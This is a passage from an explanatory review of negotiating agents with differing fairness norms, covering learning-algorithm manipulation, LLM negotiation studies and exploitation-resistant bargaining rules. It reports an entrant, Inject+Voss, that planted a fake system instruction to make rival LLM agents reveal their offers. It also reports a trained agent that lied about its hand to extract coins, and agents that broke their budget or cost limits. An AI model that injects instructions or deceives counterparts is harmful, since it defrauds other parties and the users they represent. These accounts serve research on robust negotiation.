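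Godfather earned less than Bully in Chicken, but Littman and Stone point out that two Godfathers would cooperate, while two Bullies would crash. This is true of Chicken, where (3, 3) is an obvious target for both players. In the running game, both concerts give each player more than it can guarantee itself alone, which is 4/3 for player 1 and 2/3 for player 2. A Godfather could therefore use its threats to enforce either concert as the norm. If player 1 chose Bach and player 2 chose Stravinsky, each would treat the other's first move as a refusal and punish it.

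### Which learners limit the loss

As the previous section explained, a stubborn player can get at least about its Stackelberg value, the payoff from announcing a strategy first, against any no-regret learner. Deng and colleagues also asked when the stubborn player can get more. It can't if the learner has only two actions. The only possible changes to the learner's play are then to replace every action with the first, replace every action with the second, or swap the two. The gain from swapping is the sum of the gains from the two replacements, which a no-regret learner keeps small. So the learner also has no swap regret, the stronger guarantee that caps the stubborn player's payoff.

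With three actions, a learner can lose more. Many popular algorithms, including multiplicative weights, are *mean-based*, that is, they nearly always play the action with the highest total payoff so far. Deng and colleagues constructed a game in which an optimizer can exploit this. Each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first and the learner's second, and ε is a very small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
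|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer's Stackelberg value is 0, but it can average about 1 a round by playing Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. Suppose ε is 0.01. During the first half, the learner plays Left, because Left is the only action with a positive total. At the halfway point, the totals are 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. When the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left's total falls below zero within a few rounds. Middle is the best response to Bottom, but it gains only one point a round and needs the whole second half to make up its deficit. The learner therefore plays Right almost to the end, and the optimizer gets 2 each time.

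The learner ends with about 0, and no single action would have given it more over all 1,000 rounds, so it has almost no regret. Its *swap* regret is large, because playing Middle whenever it played Right would have earned it nearly 500 points. An algorithm with no swap regret would have switched from Right to Middle.

The example suggests a risk for agents that learn which norm to play, although Deng and colleagues did not study norms. An agent that chooses among three or more norms by their total past payoffs could lose more to a counterpart that changes which norm it appeals to over time than to one that always insists on the same norm.

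According to *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025), the no-regret algorithms that are *non-manipulable* in ordinary two-player games are exactly those with no swap regret. An algorithm is non-manipulable if, in the long run, an optimizer playing against it can do no better by changing strategy over time than by repeating one fixed choice, possibly a randomised one. No other algorithm does better than a no-swap-regret algorithm against every possible optimizer in the long run, but this is not true of some standard no-regret algorithms.

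The guarantee is weaker in settings closer to real negotiation. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the optimizer's advantage can take a very long time to disappear. The guarantee also requires stronger conditions than no swap regret in games with private information or sequential moves. Bargaining often has both features, since parties conceal what a deal is worth to them and respond to each other's offers.

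Protecting several learners at once is harder still. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, consider sellers whose pricing algorithms operate in the same marketplace, with the marketplace owner as the optimizer. The owner may be able to manipulate the sellers as a group even if every seller's algorithm has no swap regret. Sharing private random numbers among the sellers would solve this, but competitors may not trust each other enough to do so, and regulators often restrict what they may share. Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that resist manipulation without shared randomness, but these must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They prove that no efficient method can avoid this difficulty in general, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

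None of these guarantees prevents a learner from giving in to a fixed demand. A learner is even more exposed to such demands than a norm-adaptive agent, because it has no criterion for rejecting a demand as unreasonable. In the earlier game with equilibria (15, 10) and (1, 11), player 2 can insist on the second, and a learning player 1 will eventually accept 1 because the alternative is 0. Compared with (15, 10), player 2 gains one point and player 1 loses fourteen. An agent that accepts only impartial norms would hold out for (15, 10).

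## Accommodation and exploitation in language-model negotiators

Designers wrote short lists of norms for the agents in the 2021 experiments. A negotiator built on a language model usually has no such list. How readily it concedes depends on its training and on its *prompt*, the written instructions it receives before the talks begin.

A language-model negotiator may accept worse terms because it accepts the other side's idea of fairness, as a norm-adaptive policy does. It may also give way to anyone who presses, whatever their grounds, or bargain badly and overlook a better deal. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, people made concessions out of fairness, while language models in the same game bargained conservatively and accepted most offers. Most studies report only how often agents reach a deal and on what terms, which isn't enough to distinguish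 these explanations.

### Warmth in a large competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) provides the most data. In February 2025, entrants from dozens of countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and negotiated with each other in a round-robin tournament. One of the three cases was *distributive*, meaning that one side's gain was the other's loss. The other two, a rental contract and a job offer, were *integrative*, meaning that the two sides could trade concessions across several issues. The first version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations and the later one over 180,000.

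A second model, GPT-4.5, gave each prompt separate scores from 0 to 100 for warmth and dominance. In the first version, 68% of the distributive records and 69% of the integrative ones ended in a deal. The regression coefficients imply that, in the distributive case, an agent with a warmth score of 0 had about a 55% chance of a deal, and one with a score of 100 had about a 73% chance. Dominance made almost no difference to the chance of a deal.

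In integrative negotiations that ended in a deal, the warmest agents earned slightly less than the coldest, by about 61 points out of roughly 1,800. The difference was not significant in the distributive case. When failed negotiations are included, the warmest agents earned about 259 points more than the coldest in the integrative cases, because they failed less often. However, individual results varied widely, and warmth and dominance together explained less than 1% of the variation in points.

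An agent can be warm without giving way. Therapist 2.0, for example, scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its prompt told it to build rapport above all but also, as MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports, to use what it learned to extract all the value it could. It did well at reaching deals and claiming value. Another agent, The Art of the Deal, scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth, and drove away so many counterparts that it claimed little value. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and will keep negotiating anyway.

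The counterparts were other entrants' agents, some with ruthless instructions. Entrants fixed their prompts before the tournament, so nobody could tailor demands to a particular warm opponent. Flexibility can look better in this kind of test than it would against counterparts that respond to it.

One entrant, Inject+Voss, found a partial way around this limit. It sent its counterpart what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from the counterpart's opening offer to its final one, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. It then applied pressure whenever the counterpart proposed worse terms than it had revealed. This made Inject+Voss one of the best agents at claiming value, although its counterparts' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4%. A strategic demander needs information about what its counterpart will accept, and a language model may disclose it.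 The overall winner, NegoMate, had safeguards against such disclosure. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed.

### Agreeable agents and the decision to accept

*SOTOPIA-S4* (2025) assigned personalities directly to agents in simulated job negotiations. Highly agreeable candidates reached a deal with an AI hiring manager 95% of the time and averaged more points than disagreeable candidates, who never reached one. The difference in points therefore reflects the loss from failing to reach a deal and doesn't measure how much agreeable candidates concede within one.

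Two experiments on disputes give an idea of how much negotiators can lose by being accommodating. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), agreeable buyers seeking a refund had given up more than 40% of it by the final turns, while disagreeable buyers stayed below 10% for most of the conversation. The agreeable buyers settled more often. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) found that higher agreeableness lowered GPT-4's scores as both buyer and seller, whereas no personality trait predicted the scores of human negotiators. None of the counterparts in these experiments had learned to exploit agreeable agents.

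An agent can make concessions and still refuse to agree to a deal. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) compared disagreeable agents with controls instructed never to accept an offer. Disagreeable GPT-4o agents moved away from their opening offer in 90% of runs, compared with 95% for agents with no assigned personality, but they accepted a deal in only 1%. Such an agent is not firm in the sense used here, because a firm utilitarian player 1 would refuse Stravinsky but accept Bach at once.

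Two related studies had driving agents bargain over road space with either fair or aggressive objectives. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), 750 of 1,080 trials (69.4%) ended in agreement, and fair objectives generally produced more agreement than pairing two aggressive agents. *Sharing the Road* (2026) found that mutual concessions helped agents agree but left some of the road unallocated, so what one side gave up did not always benefit the other. When only one side had a fair objective, the agreement rate differed by up to 29 percentage points depending on which side it was.

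These experiments contrast fairness with aggression. No utilitarian agent bargains with an egalitarian one, so the experiments can't show whether an agent would accept a norm other than its own.

### Concessions that are mistakes

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over the prices of 50 real products. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, with five buyer budgets, for a total of 20,250 negotiations. The seller knew the wholesale cost and tried to maximise profit, while the buyer tried to get the lowest price.

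As sellers, GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models closed many deals at thin margins, while GPT-4o-mini had the highest margins but closed few deals. This fits the expected trade-off between margins and agreement, but it does not fully explain the weaker sellers' low margins, because GPT-4.1 balanced the two and earned 13.3 times GPT-3.5's total profit. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models got better prices as both buyers and sellers, which also points to differences in skill.

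Some agents made deals that their instructions ruled out, with buyers exceeding their budgets and sellers going below cost. A seller that sells below cost is ignoring its price floor rather than adopting the buyer's idea of fairness. Both errors can raise the deal rate. In one of the five conditions, the buyer's budget was only 80% of the wholesale cost, so no price could satisfy both agents' limits and every deal was a mistake. GPT-3.5 and the smaller of the two Qwen models had above-average deal rates at every budget level, including this one.

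A language-model agent can understand the other side and still bargain poorly. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents information about what their counterparts valued. The agents modelled these preferences accurately and early, but did not reliably use them to get more of what they themselves wanted. Opening offers largely determined the final terms. When agents had to state what they wanted in return for each concession before making an offer, their individual turns looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

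Agreement alone is therefore weak evidence of success. *From Chats to Markets* defines a region of deals that are nearly efficient and reasonably balanced. A fully efficient deal falls in this region only if each side gets at least 28% of the gains. Across 160 tasks, GPT-5.4 and Claude reached the region only about 8% of the time.

A weak negotiating agent can cost its user money without the user noticing. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded real goods for the company's employees and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. People represented by Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger model, got better outcomes than those represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the 69 participants each had a $100 budget and that those with the weaker agents didn't know they were losing out.

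Frontier models bargain better than GPT-3.5 did, but they can still struggle with difficult counterparts. GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business-school students in *PieArena* (2026). In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), buyers faced sellers prompted to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse nearly every offer. On the paper's measure of how good a bargain the buyer got, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort scored 0.419 against the begging seller and 0.016 against the unyielding one. A smaller Qwen model trained on negotiation outcomes scored 0.699 and 0.133.

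The unyielding seller held out because it was instructed to, not because it expected the buyer to give in, so it resembles an honest holder of a norm more than a strategic demander. A low score against it may partly reflect how little it would concede to any buyer.

We also cannot judge an agent's reasons from its language. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) associates talk of fairness with the firmer negotiating style. It classifies Claude Opus 4.6 as an "anchor-and-hold" negotiator, a type that frames its offers in terms of value and fairness and explicitly tracks its concessions. The agents that drift towards the other side's price sound warm and accommodating.

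### A counterpart trained to exploit

*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) found that its agents achieved high joint welfare but were exploitable. It assigned the role of exploiter to Germany in one game and to France and Russia in another. More recent work replaces these assigned exploiters with ones that learn which behavior benefits them.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) introduces Trust-and-Split, a game in which two agents divide ten coins each round. Each agent receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each sends one message, and then both say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Every round ends in a division, so there is no agreement rate to report.

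Both agents do best in the long run if they reveal their hands truthfully and give all the coins to whoever values them more. One then gets 100 and the other 0, and since each has the winning hand half the time, both average 50. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways. *Selfish* agents maximised their own reward, *cooperative* agents maximised the sum of both rewards, and *reciprocal* agents were trained with Advantage Alignment. The table gives average payoffs per round, based on 256 games for each of eight training runs.

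| First agent | Second agent | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9, 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Selfish | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Reciprocal | Reciprocal | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Reciprocal | Cooperative | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Reciprocal | Selfish | 26.2, 30.0 |

A selfish agent earns only 0.7 more against a cooperative agent than a second cooperative agent would, but it lowers its partner's payoff by 32.4. Against a reciprocal agent, it earns 30.0, compared with the 41.6 it could have earned by reciprocating. Reciprocity is therefore the best reply to itself among these three policies. Selfishness is also the best reply to itself, so making reciprocal agents available doesn't guarantee that everyone will adopt them.

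The selfish agents in the table did not train against the cooperative agents they exploited. In a further experiment, Piche and colleagues did produce a strategic demander for a particular opponent, by training a Qwen agent to maximise its own reward against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that used low reasoning effort and did not learn. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen agent began to take a growing share of the gains. It sometimes falsely claimed that its losing hand had won, for example that scissors beat rock, and that its opponent should therefore ask for fewer coins. The larger model accepted this because of a factual error, which better reasoning might have prevented, rather than as a concession to another norm.

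When the researchers instead trained a selfish learner against a fixed reciprocal agent, it could not gain by exploitation and learned to cooperate.

### How Advantage Alignment trains reciprocity

An action's *advantage* is how much more the agent earned after taking it than it would normally expect. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment adds a term that depends on the other agent. For agent 1's action in round *t*, the weight is

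*A*₁(*t*) + βγ · *A*₂(*t*) · Σ γ^(*t*−*k*) *A*₁(*k*), summed over earlier rounds *k*

Here *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the two agents' advantages, β sets the strength of the added term, and γ, the discount factor, gives more weight to recent rounds. Training favours actions that help agent 2 when agent 1 has done well recently (a positive sum) and actions that hurt agent 2 when agent 1 has done badly (a negative sum).

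Suppose β and γ are both 1, and an action has an advantage of 1 for agent 1 and 3 for agent 2. If agent 1's earlier advantages add up to 2, the weight is 1 + 3 × 2 = 7, and the action becomes more likely. If they add up to −2, the weight is 1 + 3 × (−2) = −5, and the action becomes less likely. Agent 1 therefore learns to be generous after good treatment but not after bad treatment.

Prompting alone achieved less than training. An untrained model instructed to play tit-for-tat reciprocated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but did not cooperate robustly in Trust-and-Split or in a similar game without messages. But two of the eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down. Training also requires access to both agents' advantages, although the finished agent does not, so a company that doesn't know its future counterparts would have to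 train against stand-ins.

Trust-and-Split has an obvious cooperative target, because giving the coins to whoever values them more is best for both agents over time. The reciprocal agent can therefore treat a large demand from the losing hand as an offence. In Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, a demand for Stravinsky could be either an offence or an honest appeal to equality. Piche and colleagues did not test a game with this ambiguity.

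### A test for accepting another norm

None of these studies isolates the willingness to accept another fairness norm, but a few come near. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 played repeated Bach or Stravinsky. It chose its own favourite in every round, whereas people typically learn to take turns. *FAIRGAME* (2025) found wide differences between models in the same kind of game. By the end, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly with a copy of itself, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. But the paper's plot shows only whether the players matched, so we can't tell whether they took turns or one always gave in.

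*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* varies the norms, but its agents did not follow them reliably. One agent scored 5.170 on the utilitarian measure with utilitarian instructions, but 5.541 with prioritarian instructions, which give extra weight to people who are worse off. A test of norm acceptance would first have to confirm that the agent can apply the norms.

The running game could be adapted into such a test. The language model is player 1, and player 2 insists on Stravinsky every week. One condition uses the usual payoffs. In the other, Bach gives (4, 3) and Stravinsky gives (2, 3.5). Player 1's payoffs are the same in both conditions, so it loses the same amount by giving way. But no impartial norm supports always choosing Stravinsky in the altered game, because swapping the players' Stravinsky payoffs gives (3.5, 2), which is worse for both players than Bach's (4, 3).

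A third condition returns to the usual payoffs but lets player 1 stay at home for a guaranteed 3. Going to Stravinsky for a payoff of 2 is then worse than staying at home, but an agreeable agent might still go.

| Why player 1 gives way | Usual game | Altered game | Usual game, home pays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It accepts the egalitarian norm | gives way | holds out | stays at home |
| It is agreeable | gives way | gives way | gives way |
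| It considers only its own payoff | gives way | gives way | stays at home |

Each model would first play against one partner that announces it will always choose Bach and another that announces it will always choose Stravinsky. Unless a model matches both announced choices, its concessions in the main test can't be interpreted, because they may reflect poor skill. The main test should also vary player 2's tone while keeping its demands the same, since a model that follows the egalitarian norm should concede whether or not the message is warm.

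Researchers could then measure exploitability as Piche and colleagues did, by fixing player 1's policy and training player 2 to maximise its own payoff. If player 1 accepts the egalitarian norm, player 2 should learn to insist on Stravinsky in the usual game. In the altered game, the same player 1 should hold out for Bach, and player 2 should learn to go along. A player 1 that is merely agreeable would lose two points a week in both games.

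## Accepting an unfair deal only when the demander also loses

Player 2 has an incentive to exploit a flexible player 1, because player 2 gets 2 by insisting on Stravinsky and only 1 by accepting Bach. Player 1 could remove this incentive and still sometimes concede, as long as it conceded only on terms that leave player 2 with less than 1. It would not need to know whether player 2 is an honest egalitarian or a strategic demander, since either would get less by insisting than by accepting Bach. Yudkowsky (2013) turned this idea into a general rule in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, written after a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety organisation.

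### Yudkowsky's rule

Yudkowsky's example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, mutual cooperation gives (3, 3), mutual defection gives (2, 2), and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. The agents can read each other's source code, so they can make binding agreements without outside enforcement. Cooperating throughout gives (12, 12), which agent 1 considers fair, and defecting throughout gives (8, 8).

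Suppose agent 2 will cooperate in only three of the four rounds, and only if agent 1 cooperates in all four. Agent 2 would then get 14 and agent 1 would get 9, which is more than the 8 it would get without a deal. Yudkowsky still thinks agent 1 should refuse, because counterparts that know it will settle for 9 have no reason to offer it 12.

Suppose agent 2 sincerely believes that (11, 13) is fair. (The game cannot produce these exact payoffs, since agent 2 can get at most about 12.7 when agent 1 gets 11, but the argument doesn't depend on this.) Agent 1 should also refuse this deal, because agent 2 would get more than 12 by having a norm that favours it. But agent 1 can safely accept (10, 11), which gives agent 2 more than the 8 it would get without a deal but less than the 12 it would have got by accepting agent 1's norm. Agent 2 can accept (10, 11) for the same reason, because agent 1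 gets less than the 11 that agent 2 thinks it deserves.

An agent should therefore accept less than its fair share only if its counterpart also gets less than it would have from the fair deal. If bargaining fails, the agent should do worse than its no-deal payoff only if its counterpart does too. Yudkowsky notes that this rules out giving in to blackmail.

In the running game, a player 1 that considers (4, 1) fair would refuse (2, 2) and the fair coin's (3, 1.5), because both give player 2 more than 1. It could accept (2, 0.9), but the players can produce such payoffs only by missing some concerts. A concession under this rule has to waste some payoff, because otherwise the demander would not lose by demanding it.

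### A descending list

An agent can prepare for several degrees of disagreement by listing the deals it will accept. Yudkowsky's list starts with the outcome the agent considers fair, (100, 100), and continues with (98, 99) and (96, 98), each worse for both sides than the one before. The counterpart makes its own list, starting from its own idea of fairness, and the two settle where the lists meet.

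Suppose agent 2 thinks (97, 103) is fair and makes a list with similar steps, giving up two points for each point it takes from agent 1.

| Step | Agent 1 accepts | Agent 2 accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100, 100 | 97, 103 |
| 1 | 98, 99 | 96, 101 |
| 2 | 96, 98 | 95, 99 |
| 3 | **94, 97** | **94, 97** |

Agent 2 gets 97, less than the 100 it would have got by accepting agent 1's norm. If agent 2 had started from (94, 106), the lists would have met only at (88, 94). Each extra point agent 2 claims lowers its own payoff by one point and agent 1's by two.

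The second number in agent 1's list therefore has to fall at every step. If it stayed the same, as in (100, 100), (98, 100) and (96, 100), agent 2 would lose nothing by claiming more, and if it rose, agent 2 would gain. The penalty can be small, though, and agent 1 may lose more than agent 2.

Yudkowsky suggests that an agent might end its list well before the no-deal outcome if the terms become too lopsided. He also warns against adjusting the list to each counterpart in a way that rewards skewed ideas of fairness.

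### Refusing at random

Some games offer nothing between a fair deal and no deal, but an agent can create intermediate options by randomizing its response. In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. In *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Samin (2024) explains a rule for this game from *planecrash*, a work of fiction by Yudkowsky and a co-author.

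Twelve chips are on the table, and the responder thinks six each is fair. If the proposer keeps seven and offers five, the responder accepts with a probability just under 6/7. The proposer then expects just under 7 × 6/7 = 6 chips, so it would have done better to offer six. The responder uses the same calculation for larger demands, subtracting a slightly bigger margin as the demands grow.

| Chips offered | Accept with probability just under | Proposer expects about | Responder expects about |
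|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 6 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 75% | 6 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 67% | 6 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 60% | 6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 55% | 6 | 0.5 |

More generally, let *f* be the payoff the responder considers fair for the proposer, *d* what the proposer demands, and *n* what the proposer gets without a deal. If the responder accepts with probability *p*, the proposer expects *pd* + (1 − *p*)*n*. This is less than *f* when

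*p* < (*f* − *n*) ÷ (*d* − *n*)

A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 post proposed something close to this rule. In the four-round game, the commenter suggested accepting (11, 13) with a probability of 80%, which is (12 − 8) ÷ (13 − 8). Agent 2's expected payoff is then exactly 12, so it is indifferent between its own norm and agent 1's. A slightly lower probability would give agent 2 a reason to prefer agent 1's norm.

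Whether random refusal beats the simpler policies depends on why the proposer offered five. The table below gives the responder's expected chips when the proposer sincerely believes in the 7:5 split and when it knows the responder's policy and makes the offer that is best for itself.

| Responder's policy | Proposer sincerely offers 5 | Proposer chooses its best offer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any positive offer | 5 | 1 |
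| Refuse anything below 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Refuse at random | 4.3 | 6 |

Random refusal does as well as firmness against the strategic proposer and loses only 0.7 chips against the sincere one. Other rules also deter unfair offers, but Samin argues that this one lets an agent accept them as often as it safely can. Under a commenter's alternative, an agent accepts an offer of 4 out of 10 only 40% of the time, compared with 83% under this rule.

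For a utilitarian player 1 in the running game, *f* is 1, *d* is 2 and *n* is 0, so it should give way slightly less often than the half of the weeks worked out earlier. This improves on the earlier results for a player 1 that meets ten player 2s, four of them honest egalitarians and six willing to attend either concert. A firm player 1 averaged 2.4, and a flexible one averaged 2 once the six learned to insist on Stravinsky. With random refusal, player 1 gets about 1 from each of the four egalitarians. The other six do slightly better by going to Bach, so player 1 gets 4 from each of them and averages 2.8 overall. Full flexibility would be better only if more than two thirds of the player 2s were honest egalitarians.

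The rule works less well if a refused proposer can make another offer. Suppose two players are dividing $10, and the responder refuses a bad first offer half the time but always accepts a fair second one. Samin points out that the proposer can first try to keep $9, then offer an equal split if refused. The proposer then gets $7 on average and the responder gets $3. Samin suggests that the responder instead reject every early offer, bargain until the proposer will concede no more, and only then decide at random whether to accept.

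That remedy depends on recognising a final offer. A proposer may come back with better terms because its alternative fell through or because it learned something about what it is selling. Refusing to reopen talks would then miss a worthwhile agreement, but an exploiter can give the same reasons for coming back.

### Acceptance sets that must overlap

It isn't obvious that two agents using Yudkowsky's lists will always find a deal that both accept. *Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining* (2017) gives a condition that guarantees such a deal for any number of players. Each player has an acceptance set, which the post calls a "fair set", of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited, though it may be exploiting others. An outcome specifies how every player acts, including any randomising.

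The argument has four steps:

1. Each player has a map that takes an outcome and returns the actions the player could take without considering itself exploited. The map must always return at least one action, and if it returns two, it must also return every mixture of them. It must also have a *closed graph*: if a sequence of outcomes and acceptable responses approaches a limit, the limiting response must be acceptable at the limiting outcome.
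2. A player's acceptance set consists of the outcomes in which its own action is among those its map returns.
3. Put the players' maps together. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that some outcome is consistent with all of them at once, so it belongs to every acceptance set.
4. The outcomes in all the acceptance sets form a closed and bounded set. At least one of them is therefore Pareto-efficient within that set, and the players choose such an outcome.

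The condition excludes an acceptance set that contains only "both play B", because player 1 would have no acceptable action when player 2 plays S. But "player 1 plays B" satisfies the condition for player 1, and "player 2 plays S" satisfies it for player 2. These two sets overlap only in the outcome where the players fail to coordinate and get nothing. The theorem therefore guarantees an outcome that both players accept by their own standards, but that outcome may still be a breakdown. To avoid a breakdown, the sets must also share better outcomes.

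The post's second example shows how much players can lose from a mild disagreement. In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so each gets 1 if both always cooperate. Each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. By its own norm, each therefore deserves 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, and the other deserves 1.8 − 1 = 0.8.

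Each player also reduces what it will let the other have by 0.1 for every point that it falls short of 1.1 itself. Player 1 accepts an outcome if

*u*₂ ≤ 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − *u*₁) = 0.69 + 0.1*u*₁

and player 2's condition is the same with the players swapped. The best outcome that satisfies both gives them equal payoffs *u*, with *u* = 0.69 + 0.1*u*. So *u* = 0.69 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.77, and each player cooperates about 77% of the time. Each asked for a tenth more than an equal division would give it and ended up with almost a quarter less. Either player would have got 0.8 by accepting the other's norm, so its own skewed norm did not benefit it.

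In the third example, player 1 rejects only outcomes in which player 2 does better than player 1, and player 2 accepts any outcome in which player 2 cooperates. Both therefore accept every outcome in which player 2 cooperates, from (1, 1) to (2, −1). All of these are efficient, so the method does not choose between them. Player 1's acceptance set protects player 1 from exploitation, but not a counterpart that sets no limits of its own.

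### What honest disagreement costs

An honest egalitarian incurs the same penalty as a strategic demander, even though it does not want to exploit player 1. If player 1 is a convinced utilitarian and both players refuse at random, each independently choosing its favourite concert in half of the weeks, they meet only half of the time and average (1.5, 0.75), half of what the fair coin would give them. This is better than 0, but the whole loss comes from guarding against exploitation that neither player attempted.

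*The Commitment Races problem* describes a harsher case. Two AI systems commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but one judges fairness by the Nash solution and the other by another, such as Kalai–Smorodinsky. Each could then punish a demand that the other considers reasonable. Yudkowsky's rule limits the damage because the penalty needs to be only slightly larger than the gain from demanding more.

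A comment on Samin's post questions whether the waste stays small in realistic negotiations. Parties dividing a single sum may have similar ideas of fairness, but in deals with many dimensions their ideas could differ so much that random refusal is nearly as bad as never conceding. They could narrow the gap by adjusting their norms after repeated refusals, as the children in *planecrash* do, but a demander could exploit this willingness. Samin would probably not adjust towards a stranger's norm, and certainly not towards an asymmetric one.

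Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful method in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. Each side names the outcome it considers fair, and each gets the payoff that the *other* side considers fair for it. In the four-round game, agent 1 named (12, 12) and agent 2 named (11, 13), so agent 1 gets 11 and agent 2 gets 12. Both do better than in Yudkowsky's outcome of (10, 11).

When player 1 is utilitarian and player 2 is egalitarian, their payoffs in the running game are (2, 1). This equals the limit on cross-play payoffs that Stastny and colleagues derived for these norms.

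Yudkowsky's rule approaches Armstrong's method as the penalty goes to zero. In the formal example, each player's payoff is 0.8 with no penalty, 0.77 with a penalty of 0.1, and 0.5 with a penalty of 0.5. So when the penalty is 0.1, the conflicting norms cause most of the loss and the penalty adds very little.

However, with no penalty, a player has no reason to name a reasonable outcome. Player 2 gets 1 whether it names Bach or Stravinsky, because player 1's norm determines player 2's payoff. Player 1 gets 4 if player 2 names Bach and 2 if it names Stravinsky. Another commenter imagines "pirates", agents that maximise their own payoff but break ties by choosing what is worst for the other side. A pirate would always name Stravinsky, and even an agent without malice might do so because of a small error. Any penalty, however small, makes naming Bach strictly better for player 2.

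The same feature lets a player threaten the other by naming a harsher outcome, which lowers the other's payoff without lowering its own. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a player that raises its claim lowers its own payoff too. The commenter who introduced the pirates accepts a small penalty for this reason, but expects highly intelligent agents that can read each other's decision procedures to need almost none.

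A commenter also suggests giving the unclaimed value to a third party instead of destroying it. If one side thinks an even split of twelve chips is fair and the other thinks it should get seven, the first would get five chips, the second six and the third party one. But the third party gains from the disagreement, so it has a reason to bribe one side to keep it going. The method also fails if everyone has to take part in the deal, because nobody is left to receive the surplus.

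### Scales, hidden payoffs and outside options

Yudkowsky acknowledges that payoffs have no natural common scale and assumes that the agent already has a definition of the fair outcome. Given that definition, the rule needs no common scale, because it compares player 2's payoff only with what player 2 would get from another outcome. If we triple all of player 2's payoffs, the acceptance probability is 3 ÷ 6, still one half, provided that player 1 still considers Bach fair. But scale remains a problem in the choice of norm, because the same tripling changes the utilitarian norm's choice from Bach to Stravinsky, as the first section showed.

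Player 1 needs to know how much player 2 gains from its demand, and player 2 can lie about this. If player 2 claims that Stravinsky is worth 1.25 to it when it is really worth 2, player 1 will accept with a probability just under 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%. Player 2 then gets almost 1.6 on average instead of 1. Samin advises a target that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs not to give in at all. A target with partial information can give in rarely enough to be sure it doesn't reward the threat. Both choices protect against exploitation but leave the target worse off when the other side is honest.

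Outside options can cancel the penalty too. Yudkowsky's example is a buyer of paperclips who demands an unfairly low price. The seller agrees but supplies only half as many paperclips, so the buyer gains less than it would from the fair deal. This fails if the buyer can get the same offer from another seller.

Suppose a buyer values each paperclip at 3 cents and could buy 100 at a fair price of 2 cents, for a gain of 100 cents. If it instead gets only 50 at 1.5 cents each, it gains 75 cents. But if a second seller also supplies 50 at that price, the buyer gains 150 cents. To deter the buyer from demanding the lower price, the two sellers would have to keep its total gain below 100 cents, for instance by supplying 33 paperclips each.

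The *n* in the formula for random refusal can account for such options. If player 2 could do something else worth 0.5 after a missed concert, player 1 would have to accept Stravinsky with a probability below (1 − 0.5) ÷ (2 − 0.5), or one third.

### Counterparts that committed first

So far, a strategic player 2 has known player 1's policy and chosen its demand accordingly. Some counterparts cannot do this because their behaviour is fixed. Samin's example is a stone with "Threat" written on it. He argues that player 1 should still apply the rule, because giving in to stones encourages others to turn themselves into stones or send them.

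A critic in the comments replies that a driver should swerve to avoid a boulder regardless of the rule. Samin agrees if the boulder is natural, and would refuse to swerve only if someone created it to make drivers swerve. But this distinction requires player 1 to judge where a demand came from, which the rule had seemed to make unnecessary.

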